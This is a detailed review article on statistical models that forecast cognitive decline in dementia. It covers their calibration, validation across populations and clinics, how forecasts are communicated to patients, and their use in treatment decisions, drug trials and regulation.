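Suppose a fifth of patients lose 4 MMSE points a year and the others lose 0.5. The average loss is 1.2 points. If half of the fast decliners leave before anyone can measure their decline, the average among those who remain is 0.9. A model trained on the remaining patients would underestimate the average decline in the full group, and an interval based on its errors would miss many of the steepest declines.

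External validation may not reveal this, because the test cohort loses people too. Hüppi and colleagues required three clinical visits in both cohorts, and Fogel and colleagues required a year of follow-up in both. If fast decliners are missing from both datasets in the same way, the model will appear to work in the new cohort.

Many people with dementia will die before the date of a five-year forecast, and an MMSE forecast applies only if the person is alive and able to take the test. A useful forecast for a family would also give the probability that the person will be able to take it, but neither Hüppi's nor Fogel's model does.

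### Tests in under-represented groups

There is little direct evidence on how well MMSE forecasts work for Black, Hispanic or Asian patients. The Singapore cohort is the clearest test in an Asian population, but it comes from a rich country with specialist memory clinics. Fogel and colleagues argue that models based on pen-and-paper tests could help in low-income countries, but forecasts seem not to have been tested there. Their own data come from Britain and North America, and their 40 Minder participants included four Asian people and one Black person.

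Results for other outcomes are concerning. The review that gives ADNI's recruitment target also describes an audit of three kinds of model for predicting Alzheimer's progression. All three had lower sensitivity for Hispanic, Black and Asian participants than for non-Hispanic White participants, so they missed a larger share of the people who went on to progress. The models performed similarly for men and women.

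*Comparable performance of the NACC Uniform Data Set version 3* (2025) found that a standard set of cognitive tests tracked change about equally well in African American and White participants, even though their initial scores differed. This supports forecasting change instead of relying on a fixed cut-off. But the participants were mostly well-educated volunteers, and the analysis did not include Hispanic or Asian people.

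A model can instead be built with data from the group it will be used for. *An integrated lifestyle-, genetic- and metabolomics-based prediction model for mild cognitive aging in the HCHS/SOL* (2026) does this for change in overall cognition in a large cohort of Hispanic and Latino adults in the United States. This removes the need to assume that patterns in ADNI also apply to this group, but the models do not predict progression to dementia.

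### What local data can restore

The simplest repair is *recalibration*, which keeps the model and corrects its forecasts with a straight line:

corrected forecast = a + b × original forecast

A clinic would estimate a and b from patients whose outcomes it knows. The constant a corrects forecasts that are too high or too low on average, and b corrects forecasts that are too extreme or too moderate.

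Hüppi and colleagues do not report trying this, but their results allow a rough estimate of the possible benefit. If the model trained on ADNI overestimated decline in OASIS-3 by 0.35 points a year, the full difference between the cohorts, then correcting only its average prediction would raise its R² from 0.18 to about 0.32, nearly the 0.33 of a model trained within OASIS-3. The real gain would probably be smaller, since a model given people's diagnoses should already predict less decline in a healthier cohort.

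Correcting the average does not require many patients. With an RMSE of 0.85 points a year, 50 local patients would give a standard error of about

0.85 / √50 = 0.12 points a year

Forecast errors from the same 50 patients could be used to calibrate new conformal intervals. Coverage would average at least 90% if later patients were like these 50, but it would vary from one set of 50 to another, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Separate intervals for people with MCI and dementia would need more patients.

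Recalibration with a positive b does not change how a model ranks patients, so the plasma biomarker models would still have a C-index of about 0.55 in AIBL after recalibration. When a model ranks patients this poorly, researchers have to retrain it on data from local patients.

Wang, Erus and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Machine Learning Diagnostic Models to New Populations*, tested a way to do this with 10% of the data from the new group. They trained the model again on both groups together, with a weight α that determines how much the new group counts:

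total loss = (1 − α) × average loss in the old group + α × average loss in the new group

The loss measures how badly the model fits each person. Without the weight, a small new group would have little effect on the fit compared with a large original group. The adapted models distinguished Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition with an area under the curve above 0.95 in every target group, whether the researchers grouped people by sex, age, race or cohort. Using 20% of the new data instead of 10% made no significant difference.

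Wang and colleagues tested whether the models could distinguish people with different diagnoses, but excluded anyone whose diagnosis changed, which made the task much easier than forecasting. They also used the models to predict which people with MCI would develop Alzheimer's disease within three years. For a model trained on people over 80 and applied to people under 65, adaptation raised the area under the curve from 0.73 to 0.80. In some other groups, adaptation made no difference.

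The results by race are promising but imprecise. Among Black participants with MCI, a model trained only on Black participants distinguished those who progressed from those who returned to normal with an area under the curve of 0.83 ± 0.17. Training on White participants and 10% of the Black participants raised this to 0.95 ± 0.05. Wang and colleagues say their approach needs testing in larger samples of Black and Asian people. The gap between using 10% of the local data and using all of it was largest when cohorts differed in scanners and procedures.

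None of these experiments involved forecasts of MMSE scores, for which local data are harder to get. A clinic can record a patient's diagnosis on the day of the scan, but to recalibrate a two-year forecast it has to wait two years for the outcomes, and some patients will have died or stopped coming by then.

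## Simpler models built for the memory clinic

A clinic may have to wait years for the outcomes it needs to recalibrate a forecast, but it can choose a model that has no neural network and that its staff can check by hand. One such model, from Amsterdam, forecasts MMSE scores over about five years. Another, PRISM, tracks a person's memory scores across visits and flags apparent declines.

### The Amsterdam model

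The first model comes from *Predicting Cognitive Decline in Amyloid-Positive Patients With Mild Cognitive Impairment* (van der Veere, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024), which used records of 961 patients from an Amsterdam memory clinic. All had abnormal amyloid and either MCI or mild dementia. On average, they were 65 years old and had 12 years of schooling, making them younger and less educated than ADNI's volunteers.

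The researchers fitted a separate linear mixed model for each diagnosis:

MMSE after t years = average curve for similar patients + a + b × t + noise

Here a is the gap between the patient's starting level and the average curve, and b is how much faster or slower than average the patient changes. Both are unknown for a new patient, but the model estimates how much they vary between people. Drawing many pairs of values from the estimated distribution gives a range of possible trajectories that widens with time.

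The average curve could depend on age, sex, first MMSE score, APOE ε4, amyloid and phosphorylated tau in spinal fluid, and the volumes of the brain and hippocampus. The researchers then removed the predictors that added little, including the brain and hippocampal volumes. Both final models kept age, sex, first MMSE score, amyloid and tau, and the dementia model also kept APOE ε4.

| | MCI | Mild dementia |
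|---|---|---|
| Patients | 310 | 651 |
| Average MMSE at first visit | 26.4 | 22.4 |
| After 18 months | 25.8 | 19.8 |
| After 3 years | 24.2 | 15.3 |
| After 5 years | 21.0 | 7.8 |
| R² in Amsterdam (cross-validation) | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Median error in Amsterdam (points) | 2.05 | 2.83 |
| R² in ADNI | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Median error in ADNI (points) | 1.97 | 2.19 |

(The paper's abstract gives an R² of 0.15 for MCI, but its text and table give 0.17.)

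These R² values are not comparable with the 0.69 of Fogel and colleagues' Minder model in ADNI, because each Amsterdam model covers a single diagnosis and forecasts further ahead. The Amsterdam models still predicted fairly well in 598 ADNI participants who were nine years older on average. R² for dementia was lower in ADNI, but this may only mean that scores varied less there, since the median error also fell.

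The larger worry is that 828 of the 1,789 eligible patients had no second MMSE score. Among patients with dementia, those without a second score had started 1.7 points lower than those who came back. Van der Veere and colleagues argue that the missing scores should not affect the forecasts, because the model adjusts for the first score. This adjustment is enough only if patients who stayed away declined no faster than returning patients with the same first score.

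### One patient's range

The paper gives the example of a 66-year-old man with MCI, a first MMSE score of 27 and typical spinal-fluid results. Anyone can calculate his expected score after five years from the published coefficients. The model measures time from 2.3 years after the first visit, so five years becomes 2.7:

25.4 − 0.99 × 2.7 − 0.209 × 2.7² + 0.0141 × 2.7³ = 21.5

His age, sex, first score and spinal-fluid results determine the values 25.4 and 0.99. The paper reports an expected score of 21.0, with a 95% confidence interval of 20.9 to 23.0. An estimate normally lies near the middle of its interval, so the 21.0 is probably an error.

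That interval describes only the uncertainty in the *average* for men like him. When the researchers simulated individual trajectories, 90% of the scores after five years lay between 13 and 30. A score of 13 is below the threshold of 15 that they use for moderate dementia, and 30 is a perfect score. The simulations vary a and b but apparently leave out the noise in a single test. Adding it would hardly change a range this wide, but it would matter for a forecast of next year's score.

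The model can also estimate when a patient will reach a certain score. For a patient with MCI, a first MMSE score of 28 and a relatively mild amyloid result, van der Veere and colleagues predict a score of 20 after 6.0 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 6.7. This is again the range for an average, though a family could easily take it as the range for their relative. Six years is slightly beyond the roughly five years that the data cover.

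The paper reports errors and R² but not coverage, so it is unclear whether 90% of real scores fall within the individual ranges. The ranges at least look wide enough to reflect the uncertainty in the forecasts, unlike the ensemble and variational intervals of Mobeirek and Mao.

### From prototype to consultation

The researchers put the model online as a prototype calculator. In 2024, Courthouse News reported that it was available for research and that the next step was an app. By October 2025, the model was part of ADappt, a set of online tools for Dutch memory clinics (Hendriksen, de Rijke and colleagues, 2025, *Usability and feasibility of ADappt*).

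Their study tested ADappt with an older calculator instead of the MMSE model. The older calculator estimates the risk that someone with MCI will develop dementia within one, three and five years. Eight professionals at four clinics used some part of ADappt in 16 of 24 consultations, but they used the risk calculator in only one. The calculator applied only to patients with MCI, who are a minority at these clinics. In separate trial sessions, professionals also complained that it lost their data when they left the page and did not accept the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, which some clinics use instead of the MMSE. The MMSE model also covers mild dementia, so it applies to more of the clinics' patients.

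Simple models also need updating. *Revising the ABIDE MCI to dementia prediction model* (van der Veere, van Harten and colleagues, 2026) adapted a related model of dementia risk for automated spinal-fluid tests. It used data from 2,413 people with MCI from several cohorts, far more than a single clinic could collect.

### PRISM: updating a personal baseline

*From population norms to personalized trajectories* (Sahakyan and Elvevåg, 2026) introduces PRISM, a model designed for people who have had only one or two tests. PRISM forecasts word recall rather than the MMSE. In the Health and Retirement Study (HRS), a large American survey that tests people every two years, the outcome is how many words a person recalls from a list, on a scale of 0 to 20. In ADNI, it is delayed recall on another word-list test, scored from 0 to 15.

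PRISM first estimates a person's expected score from routine information such as age, education and health. It adds up a separate curve for each input, so a doctor can see how many points each one contributes. For a 54-year-old with 14 years of education who did not exercise, the expected score was 11.8 words.

It then combines this baseline with the person's actual scores by Bayes' rule. Each piece of information gets a weight of 1 divided by its variance. In HRS the baseline had a standard deviation of 2.86 points and a test score had a measurement error of 1.784, so the weights are 1/2.86² = 0.122 and 1/1.784² = 0.314. Suppose the 54-year-old recalls 9 words at the first test:

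estimated level = (0.122 × 11.8 + 0.314 × 9) / (0.122 + 0.314) = 9.8

The first score already accounts for 72% of the estimate. Older scores lose weight over time, by a factor of e^(−0.2) a year in HRS. If the person recalls 8 words two years later, the first score's weight has fallen to 0.314 × e^(−0.4) = 0.210, and

estimated level = (0.122 × 11.8 + 0.210 × 9 + 0.314 × 8) / (0.122 + 0.210 + 0.314) = 9.0

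PRISM uses this 9.0 as its forecast for the next visit, so the forecast includes no further decline. The estimate has a standard deviation of 1.24 points, so the 95% range is ±2.4 points for the person's underlying ability, or ±4.3 for the next test score once measurement error is included. Sahakyan and Elvevåg do not report the coverage of either range.

PRISM separately calculates the probability that the person is declining. It fits a straight line through the scores and combines the line's slope with a prior centred on no change. After scores of 9 and 8, the probability of decline is only 56%, which seems suitably cautious because a one-point drop is well within the noise. If a third test two years later gives a score of 6, the probability rises to 77%.

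PRISM flags a person when the probability of decline is high enough and their level is below their own starting point, adjusted for normal ageing. It requires less evidence of a downward trend when there is a sudden large drop, and it also counts a smaller drop that persists over several visits.

### Early warnings and false alarms

The researchers compared the flags with the first visit at which a person's cognitive status worsened. They counted only lasting decline, meaning a worse status at two or more visits or at the last visit.

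| | HRS | ADNI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30,664 | 1,866 |
| Decliners flagged before their status worsened | 31% | 41% |
| Decliners flagged by the visit at which it worsened | 68% | 56% |
| Median lead time | 6 years | 2 years |

The lead times apply to people whom PRISM flagged early. Most decliners got no early warning, including 69% of those in HRS.

These figures are hard to judge because the paper does not report how often PRISM flagged people who stayed well. The researchers normally chose thresholds that left at least 70% of stable people unflagged. If PRISM only just met that standard in the HRS test group of 4,600, it would have given roughly 960 false alarms and 430 early warnings. Flagging 30% of people at random would also find about 30% of the decliners. PRISM may be much better than this, but we cannot tell from the 31% without the false-alarm rate.

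In HRS, a PRISM flag can also be removed after later tests, and the false-alarm calculation counts only people whose flag was still active at their last visit. A healthy person could therefore have a worrying result for two years without counting as a false alarm.

The HRS result is partly circular, because word recall makes up 20 of the 27 points that determine a person's cognitive status. The ADNI test avoids most of this circularity by using doctors' diagnoses. Sahakyan and Elvevåg call the ADNI test external validation, but they fitted the baseline and chose the thresholds again on ADNI data. A score also lost about 62% of its weight in a year in ADNI, compared with 18% in HRS. The ADNI result suggests that the method works in a second cohort, but a clinic could not expect the same performance from the HRS version without refitting it.

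PRISM's forecasts had smaller errors than forecasts that used the average for people of the same age, sex and education, or the average of the person's own earlier scores. The paper does not compare PRISM with repeating the person's last score. PRISM was also better than a linear mixed model at identifying people whose status had worsened. But according to the supplement, PRISM's score for this comparison combined the person's slope with their current level, while the mixed model's score used only the slope. This gave PRISM an advantage, because cognitive status depends heavily on the current level.

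### What simplicity costs

Van der Veere and colleagues conclude that new statistical techniques add little accuracy. Their own comparison supports this only for linear models. Ridge regression, a linear model that shrinks the coefficients, had an R² of 0.21 for MCI and 0.32 for dementia, slightly better than the models they chose. They did not try a neural network, and their comparison with other groups' machine-learning models involves different patients.

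The comparison by Zhang and colleagues is more direct because it used the same people for every model. In all four cohorts, the neural network and AD Course Map, the model based on S-shaped curves, had average MMSE errors within about 0.2 points of each other, far less than a patient would notice. TADPOLE's simple mixed-effects model also predicted ADAS-Cog13 scores at least as well as the teams' models.

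A simpler model may compare worse on the width of its intervals than on accuracy. In the test by Gadd and colleagues, linear regression was almost as accurate as the Gaussian-process mixture, but its intervals were about two MMSE points wider. The mixture could adapt its intervals to the patient, whereas the Amsterdam model assumes that a and b vary by the same amount among all patients with the same diagnosis.

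A simple model is easier to check. One line of arithmetic was enough to find the likely error in the Amsterdam example, whereas finding the problem with Hariharan and colleagues' uncertainty estimates required comparing several tables. Readers can also spot odd results in a simple model's coefficients. In the Amsterdam dementia model, each copy of ε4 is associated with a decline about 0.5 points a year *slower*, although ε4 raises the risk of getting the disease. This may be due to how patients reached the clinic, so doctors should not present it as an effect of the gene.

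How much money and discomfort a simpler model saves depends on its inputs. With only age, sex and the first MMSE score, the Amsterdam model's RMSE was 3.62 points for MCI and 4.75 for dementia, compared with 3.47 and 4.65 for the version with biomarkers. That improvement alone hardly justifies a spinal-fluid test. But the model applies only to people with abnormal amyloid, so a patient needs a spinal-fluid test or a PET scan anyway. PRISM needs neither, and its inputs could be collected with a form and a word list.

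### What people want to know

In *Communication about diagnosis, prognosis, and prevention in the memory clinic*, a European survey, 84% of professionals agreed that people without dementia should get a personalised prognosis. But *Clinicians' communication with patients receiving a MCI diagnosis* found that Dutch doctors who mentioned the risk of dementia gave it only in general terms, never for the individual patient. Old-age psychiatrists in Scotland referred to rates of progression from MCI to dementia anywhere between 5% and 50%, according to *Assessing and disclosing test results for 'mild cognitive impairment'*, so even a forecast with a wide range would be more consistent.

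Visser, Pelt and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainties when disclosing diagnostic test results for (Alzheimer's) dementia*, recorded 78 consultations in which doctors explained test results. The doctors expressed uncertainty in 57 of them, most often about the diagnosis or how the symptoms would develop. Patients or carers prompted more than a third of these remarks. Whether the remarks helped or distressed patients is unknown.

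Patients and carers mostly want to know about things other than test scores. Schoenborn and Amjad (2025), in *Care Partner Views On A Prognosis-Informed Dementia Roadmap*, interviewed nine carers, who asked about life expectancy, unsafe behaviour, and when the person would need supervision or help with personal care. Patients who tried ADappt's results page wanted to know about driving. Van der Meer, Knippenberg and colleagues, in *Anticipating the Future in an Uncertain Present*, found that people with unexplained memory complaints also wanted information other than test scores. Most of them thought a prognostic test would help them prepare. A doctor would have to interpret a forecast of 21 on the MMSE before it could answer any of these questions.

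### A range or a single number

Advice on how to present risk is fairly consistent. *Development and Usability of ADappt* recommends numbers, preferably frequencies such as "20 out of 100 people similar to you", over words such as "unlikely", which people interpret very differently. *Dementia risk communication* also recommends pictures and a clear time frame, but its evidence comes from cancer care.

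The evidence on ranges also comes from cancer. *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care* describes an experiment that compared a median survival time with worst-case, typical and best-case scenarios. More patients thought the three scenarios would make sense, help them plan and be reassuring. The experiment measured what patients preferred, which may differ from what they understood. People with memory problems might also find three scenarios harder to remember than one number.

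*Estimating scenarios for survival time in patients with advanced melanoma* defines the worst-case scenario as the shortest 10% of survival times, the typical case as the middle 50%, and the best case as the longest 10%. The same method works for the man in the Amsterdam example if his possible scores roughly follow a bell curve. A doctor could tell him that of 100 men like him, about 10 would score 15 or less after five years, about 50 would score between 18 and 25, and about 10 would score 28 or more. This is easier to picture than "21.5, with a 90% range of 13 to 30", and it makes clear that doing well is possible. The doctor would still have to explain what a score of 18 would mean for his daily life.

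A forecast can also do harm. *Evaluating dementia risk prediction in mild cognitive impairment* (2026) estimated that using a risk tool without a highly effective treatment could reduce patients' quality-adjusted life years, because knowing they are at high risk affects their quality of life. In *Communicating the risk of psychiatric in-patient or enhanced community care in dementia*, patients and carers welcomed an app that would predict crises, but professionals thought it would be useful only if services could offer something to people at high risk.

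## Decisions about treatment, trial entry and approval

The drugs lecanemab and donanemab remove amyloid from the brain and modestly slow decline in early Alzheimer's disease. Patients whose disease is too advanced can't start them, so a forecast of next year's MMSE score could help a doctor decide how urgently to refer a patient.

Suppose a clinic treats only people who score at least 20, and a model forecasts that a patient will score 21 in a year. If the forecast follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

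P(score below 20) = Φ((20 − 21) / σ)

This probability is 31% for a standard deviation of 2 points and 11% for one of 0.8. A doctor who fast-tracks anyone with more than a 20% chance of falling below the limit would fast-track this patient in the first case and leave her on the ordinary waiting list in the second. (Allowing for scores being whole numbers changes the probabilities to 23% and 3%, but not the decisions.)

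If the correct standard deviation is 2 points, the overconfident model's 90% intervals contain only 49% of scores. Its standard deviation of 0.8 points should have looked suspicious anyway, because measurement error alone is larger.

Overconfidence matters most for patients whose forecast is near the limit of 20. For a patient with a forecast of 27, both models give an almost zero chance of falling below 20. At the doctor's 20% threshold, the two models lead to different decisions only for forecasts between about 20.7 and 21.7.

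Using the wrong kind of interval can have a bigger effect. For the man in the Amsterdam example, the 95% confidence interval for the average score after five years was 20.9 to 23.0. Misread as a range for his own score, it would suggest less than a 1% chance of scoring below 20. The 90% range for individual scores was 13 to 30. If those scores follow a bell curve, with a mean of 21.5 and a standard deviation of about 5.2, his chance of scoring below 20 is about 39%.

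### Net benefit

Coverage and scoring rules measure the quality of a forecast, but not whether it improves decisions. *Net benefit*, which Vickers and Elkin proposed in 2006, does this by counting the good and bad decisions that a forecast leads to:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the probability above which the doctor acts. A true positive is a fast-tracked patient who would otherwise have fallen below the limit, and a false positive is one who would have stayed above it. With t at 20%, the weight on false positives is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, which means the doctor considers four unnecessary fast-tracks as bad as one missed patient.

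In a hypothetical clinic with 300 patients, 100 have a forecast of 19, 100 a forecast of 21 and 100 a forecast of 24. If the correct standard deviation is 2 points, about 102 patients will fall below 20.

| Strategy | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model (SD 2) | 100 | 100 | 0.25 |
| Overconfident model (SD 0.8) | 69 | 31 | 0.20 |
| Fast-track everyone | 102 | 198 | 0.18 |
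| Fast-track nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two models make identical point forecasts, but the calibrated model's advantage in net benefit over the overconfident one is equivalent to about 14 extra true positives among the 300 patients. With a threshold of 5%, the two models would lead to the same decisions and therefore have the same net benefit.

A miscalibrated model can also be worse than no model. If every patient at the clinic had a forecast of 21, following the overconfident model would mean fast-tracking nobody, for a net benefit of 0. Fast-tracking everyone without the model would have a net benefit of 0.14.

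Researchers can calculate net benefit from existing cohorts, so they can check a forecast's usefulness before a trial without collecting new data. But the calculation assumes that doctors follow the forecast and that fast-tracking helps the patients who need it, and both assumptions may be wrong.

### Who can have lecanemab and donanemab

The US labels for both drugs have no MMSE limit. The lecanemab label, in the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (July 2026), and the donanemab label, Eli Lilly's *KISUNLA- donanemab-azbt injection, solution* (July 2025), recommend starting treatment in people with MCI or mild dementia after a test has confirmed amyloid. (The FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration.)

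The numerical limits come from the trials. The lecanemab trials enrolled people who scored 22 to 30, according to the August 2025 version of the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*. The range for donanemab was 20 to 28, according to the FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots Kisunla*. Expert recommendations for American clinics use 22 to 30 for lecanemab and 20 to 30 for donanemab, so the example's limit of 20 is realistic for donanemab.

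The main risk is *amyloid-related imaging abnormalities* (ARIA), meaning swelling or bleeding visible on a brain scan. Most people with ARIA have no symptoms, but it can be fatal. The table gives placebo rates in brackets where the trial had a placebo group.

| | Lecanemab | Donanemab, original dosing | Donanemab, recommended dosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of treatment | 18 months | 18 months | 12 months |
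| Any ARIA | 21% (9%) | 36% (14%) | 29% |
| ARIA with symptoms | 3% | 6% (swelling only) | 3% (swelling only) |
| Any ARIA, two copies of APOE ε4 | 45% (22%) | 55% (22%) | not given |
| Any ARIA, one copy | 19% (9%) | 36% (13%) | not given |
| Any ARIA, no copies | 13% (4%) | 25% (12%) | not given |
| Brain haemorrhage over 1 cm | 0.7% (0.1%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 1% |

The trials differed in design, so these figures do not reliably show which drug is safer. The recommended schedule for donanemab starts with smaller doses, which lowered the rate of ARIA.

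The US labels for lecanemab and donanemab recommend an APOE test before treatment, but people with two copies of ε4 can still have the drugs. The European Medicines Agency's *Kisunla* limits donanemab to people with one copy or none, and EMA recommended the same restriction for lecanemab. Doctors in the European Union also can't give donanemab to people who take anticoagulants or have more than four microbleeds on a scan, and they have to stop treatment after 18 months at most.

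Patients also need repeated MRI scans. The current US schedule for lecanemab is one scan before treatment and others after one, two, three and six months. The FDA (2025) added the one-month scan after analysing cases of brain swelling, a side effect that had killed some patients.

Patients and clinicians have to weigh these risks against a small average benefit. Over 18 months, CDR-SB scores worsened by 1.21 points on lecanemab and 1.66 on placebo, a difference of 0.45 points, or 27%. An exploratory analysis found no benefit on this scale for people with two copies of ε4, who also have the highest risk of ARIA.

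An MMSE forecast helps with only a small part of this decision. It can indicate how long a patient is likely to remain eligible, but not her risk of brain haemorrhage or how much the drug would help her. Fast decliners gain the most points if a drug slows everyone's decline by the same percentage, but they may gain nothing if it works only in early disease.

### Forecasts for treated patients

Most of ADNI's long follow-up took place before these drugs were available. A model trained on that data therefore forecasts the course of the disease without the new drugs, although some participants took older drugs for symptoms. The forecast is useful to a patient deciding whether to start treatment because it describes what could happen if she goes untreated, but it no longer applies to her once she starts.

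In the lecanemab trial, a perfectly calibrated forecast for untreated patients would have overestimated the average decline in treated patients by 0.45 CDR-SB points. A coverage check might miss this error. If individual outcomes vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of 2 points, the 90% intervals would still contain about 89% of treated patients' outcomes. The direction of the misses would be more informative, because about 8% of patients would do better than their interval and only 3% would do worse.

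The same arithmetic makes forecasts unreliable for judging whether a drug is working for one person. A treated patient who scores a point better than forecast may have benefited from the drug, but many patients would score that much better than forecast without it.

Updating the model on recent patients can make its forecasts too mild. Suppose doctors treat patients who are forecast to decline quickly, and the drug slows their decline. The original forecasts will then look too pessimistic, and recalibration will make later ones milder. The next patient with the same test results may therefore go untreated, even though the earlier patients did well only because of the drug.

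Leaving treated patients out of the update does not solve this, because untreated patients often take anticoagulants, have several microbleeds or are too ill for treatment. They therefore differ from the patients for whom the decision is still open. A better model would include treatment as an input and give separate forecasts with and without it. Researchers need data from randomised trials to estimate the difference between the two forecasts fairly, since doctors do not choose at random whom to treat.

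### AMARANTH: choosing trial patients by forecast

Several drugs have lowered amyloid without improving cognition. *Solving the 'Goldilocks problem' in dementia clinical trials with multimodal AI* lists four possible reasons: the drugs may have removed too little amyloid, amyloid may be a poor guide to the disease, the cognitive tests may not be sensitive enough, or differences between patients may have hidden a benefit. If the last reason is correct, a forecast of each patient's progression could help identify those who benefited.

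In *AI-guided patient stratification improves outcomes and efficiency* (2025), Vaghari, Mohankumar and colleagues tried this on AMARANTH, a failed trial of lanabecestat, a drug that reduces amyloid production. The trial enrolled about 2,200 people with amyloid in the brain and MMSE scores of 20 to 30 (*Turning failure into success*), and it ended early because the drug seemed very unlikely to help. Vaghari and colleagues were at Cambridge, Birmingham and AstraZeneca, which helped develop the drug.

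The model used amyloid level, APOE ε4 and grey matter density in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. The researchers trained it on 256 ADNI participants to separate people who stayed stable from those who declined, and it classified 91% of them correctly in cross-validation. It gives each person an index of how far their results are from those of a typical stable person. The researchers set the boundaries between "stable", "slow" and "rapid" using the later build-up of tau in other ADNI participants, so these labels refer to tau rather than to a future cognitive score.

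They applied the model to baseline data from 1,354 AMARANTH participants and compared the change in CDR-SB over two years.

| Predicted progression | CDR-SB change on placebo | CDR-SB change on 50 mg | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.21 | 1.03 | 0.016 |
| Rapid | 2.74 | 2.86 | 0.80 |

Vaghari and colleagues report that the higher dose slowed decline by 46% in the slow group. The averages in the table imply 53%, and it is unclear where the 46% comes from. The lower dose, 20 mg, had no significant effect in either group.

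The evidence for a real benefit is weak. According to the paper's methods section, the trial's main outcome was the 13-part ADAS-Cog, on which the slow group's improvement was not significant (p = 0.37). Two doses, two groups and two outcomes gave eight comparisons. If the drug did nothing and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.016 or lower would be about 12%. The drug's effect on CDR-SB differed significantly between the two groups, but only at the 5% level.

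The slow group was also small. The reported effect size and test statistic imply that it had about 46 people per arm with two-year results. Many people had shorter follow-up because the trial ended early.

A more basic problem is that the forecast barely predicted decline on the CDR-SB. Among people on placebo, the "slow" group should have declined clearly less than the "rapid" group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.38). As a percentage of their starting scores, the slow group worsened slightly more, by 77% compared with 70%. The groups did differ significantly on the ADAS-Cog. The model may therefore have separated earlier from later disease more than slow from fast decline. If the drug's effect is real, the drug may simply work better in people with less amyloid and less atrophy.

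Vaghari and colleagues calculate that a new trial would need 82 people per arm if it enrolled only slow progressors, compared with 762 if it enrolled everyone. The calculation assumes the true effect is as large as the one they found, but effects that researchers pick out after a trial tend to be overestimates. If the true effect were half as large, a trial with 82 people per arm would have only about a 37% chance of detecting it.

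Screening would also use up some of the saving. Only about 36% of the people with two-year results seem to have been in the slow group, so a trial would need to scan about 230 people to fill each arm of 82. That could still be cheaper than treating 762 people. A new randomised trial would be the right way to test the idea.

### Using forecasts to make trials smaller

*Prognostic covariate adjustment* uses forecasts without excluding anyone from the trial. Researchers forecast how each participant would do on placebo, then adjust for those forecasts when they estimate the drug's effect. The company Unlearn.AI developed a version called PROCOVA and first tested it in Alzheimer's disease.

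EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) describes three steps:

1. Train a model on past patients to forecast outcomes under the control treatment.
2. Use the model's expected accuracy to calculate how many participants the new trial needs.
3. Estimate the drug's effect with a linear regression that includes the forecast.

For participant i, the regression in the last step is

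outcomeᵢ = a + b × treatmentᵢ + c × forecastᵢ + errorᵢ

where treatment is 1 for the drug and 0 for placebo, and b is the drug's effect. If the forecasts have a correlation of ρ with the outcomes, the unexplained variance falls by a factor of 1 − ρ², and so does the number of participants the trial needs. With a correlation of 0.4, a trial that would have needed 1,000 people needs 840.

Trials usually already adjust for a variable such as the first test score. If that score alone had a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome, the trial would need 910 people, and the model would reduce that number by only 70. The best DREAM forecasts of MMSE change had a correlation of 0.38 with the outcome, but they also used the first MMSE score, so adjusting for that score without a model would provide part of the same benefit. EMA therefore wants applicants to justify the method's advantage over ordinary adjustment.

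Forecast errors do much less harm here than in the care of one patient. The estimated effect of the drug is

b = (average outcome on drug − average outcome on placebo) − c × (average forecast for drug group − average forecast for placebo group)

Random allocation makes the two groups alike on average, so the last bracket is close to zero in a large trial. Suppose people lose 2 MMSE points on the drug and 3 on placebo, but the model forecasts a loss of 8 for both groups. The forecasts are off by 6 points and 5 points, but the bracket is zero and the estimated benefit is still 1 point. If the forecasts are unrelated to the outcomes, c will be near zero and the forecasts will have little effect on the regression's estimate. But a patient at a clinic has no comparison group to cancel out the error. If her forecast is five points too low, her family may plan for a decline that doesn't happen.

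The EMA concluded that the method is acceptable for the main analysis of phase 2 and 3 trials with continuous outcomes. The method's control of false positives does not depend on how good the model is. It uses only point forecasts, so miscalibrated prediction intervals would not affect it.

Forecast accuracy matters if researchers rely on it to recruit fewer people. Suppose they expect a correlation of 0.6 between forecast and actual outcomes, and enrol 640 people instead of 1,000. If the real correlation is 0.4, they needed 840, and the trial's chance of detecting the drug's effect falls from 90% to about 81%. To guard against this, the method's handbook recommends reducing the expected correlation by a safety factor.

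The EMA did not approve any particular model or any procedure for building one. It also warned that past data may not predict the control group's outcomes if standard treatment changes. This is now a practical concern in Alzheimer's disease because people in a placebo group may already be taking lecanemab or donanemab.

Few companies seem to use such methods so far. Notes from a meeting of drug industry statisticians and European regulators record only a few submissions that combine several measurements into one prognostic index (EFSPI, 2026).

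Selecting trial participants by forecast, as in the AMARANTH reanalysis, is riskier than adjusting for forecasts. The comparison within the selected group is still fair because its members are randomly assigned to drug or placebo, but the trial provides no evidence about people the model excluded. If regulators then approved the drug only for predicted slow progressors, a patient could miss out on treatment because of a wrong forecast, so the model would need to be as reliable as any other tool that guides individual care.

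### What regulators and reporting standards ask for

In the United States, software that analyses a brain scan to guide care is generally a medical device and needs the FDA's authorisation. A simple calculator may be exempt if doctors can check the basis of its results themselves. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices recommends that developers report performance with confidence intervals and for relevant subgroups, and plan how to monitor performance after release. Developers can also ask the FDA to approve specified future changes in advance. This could suit forecasting models, which need recalibration when they are used in a new clinic or when treatment changes.

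The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that requires an outside assessment. Developers must train and test these systems on suitably representative data, state their accuracy, allow for human oversight and monitor them once they are in use. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

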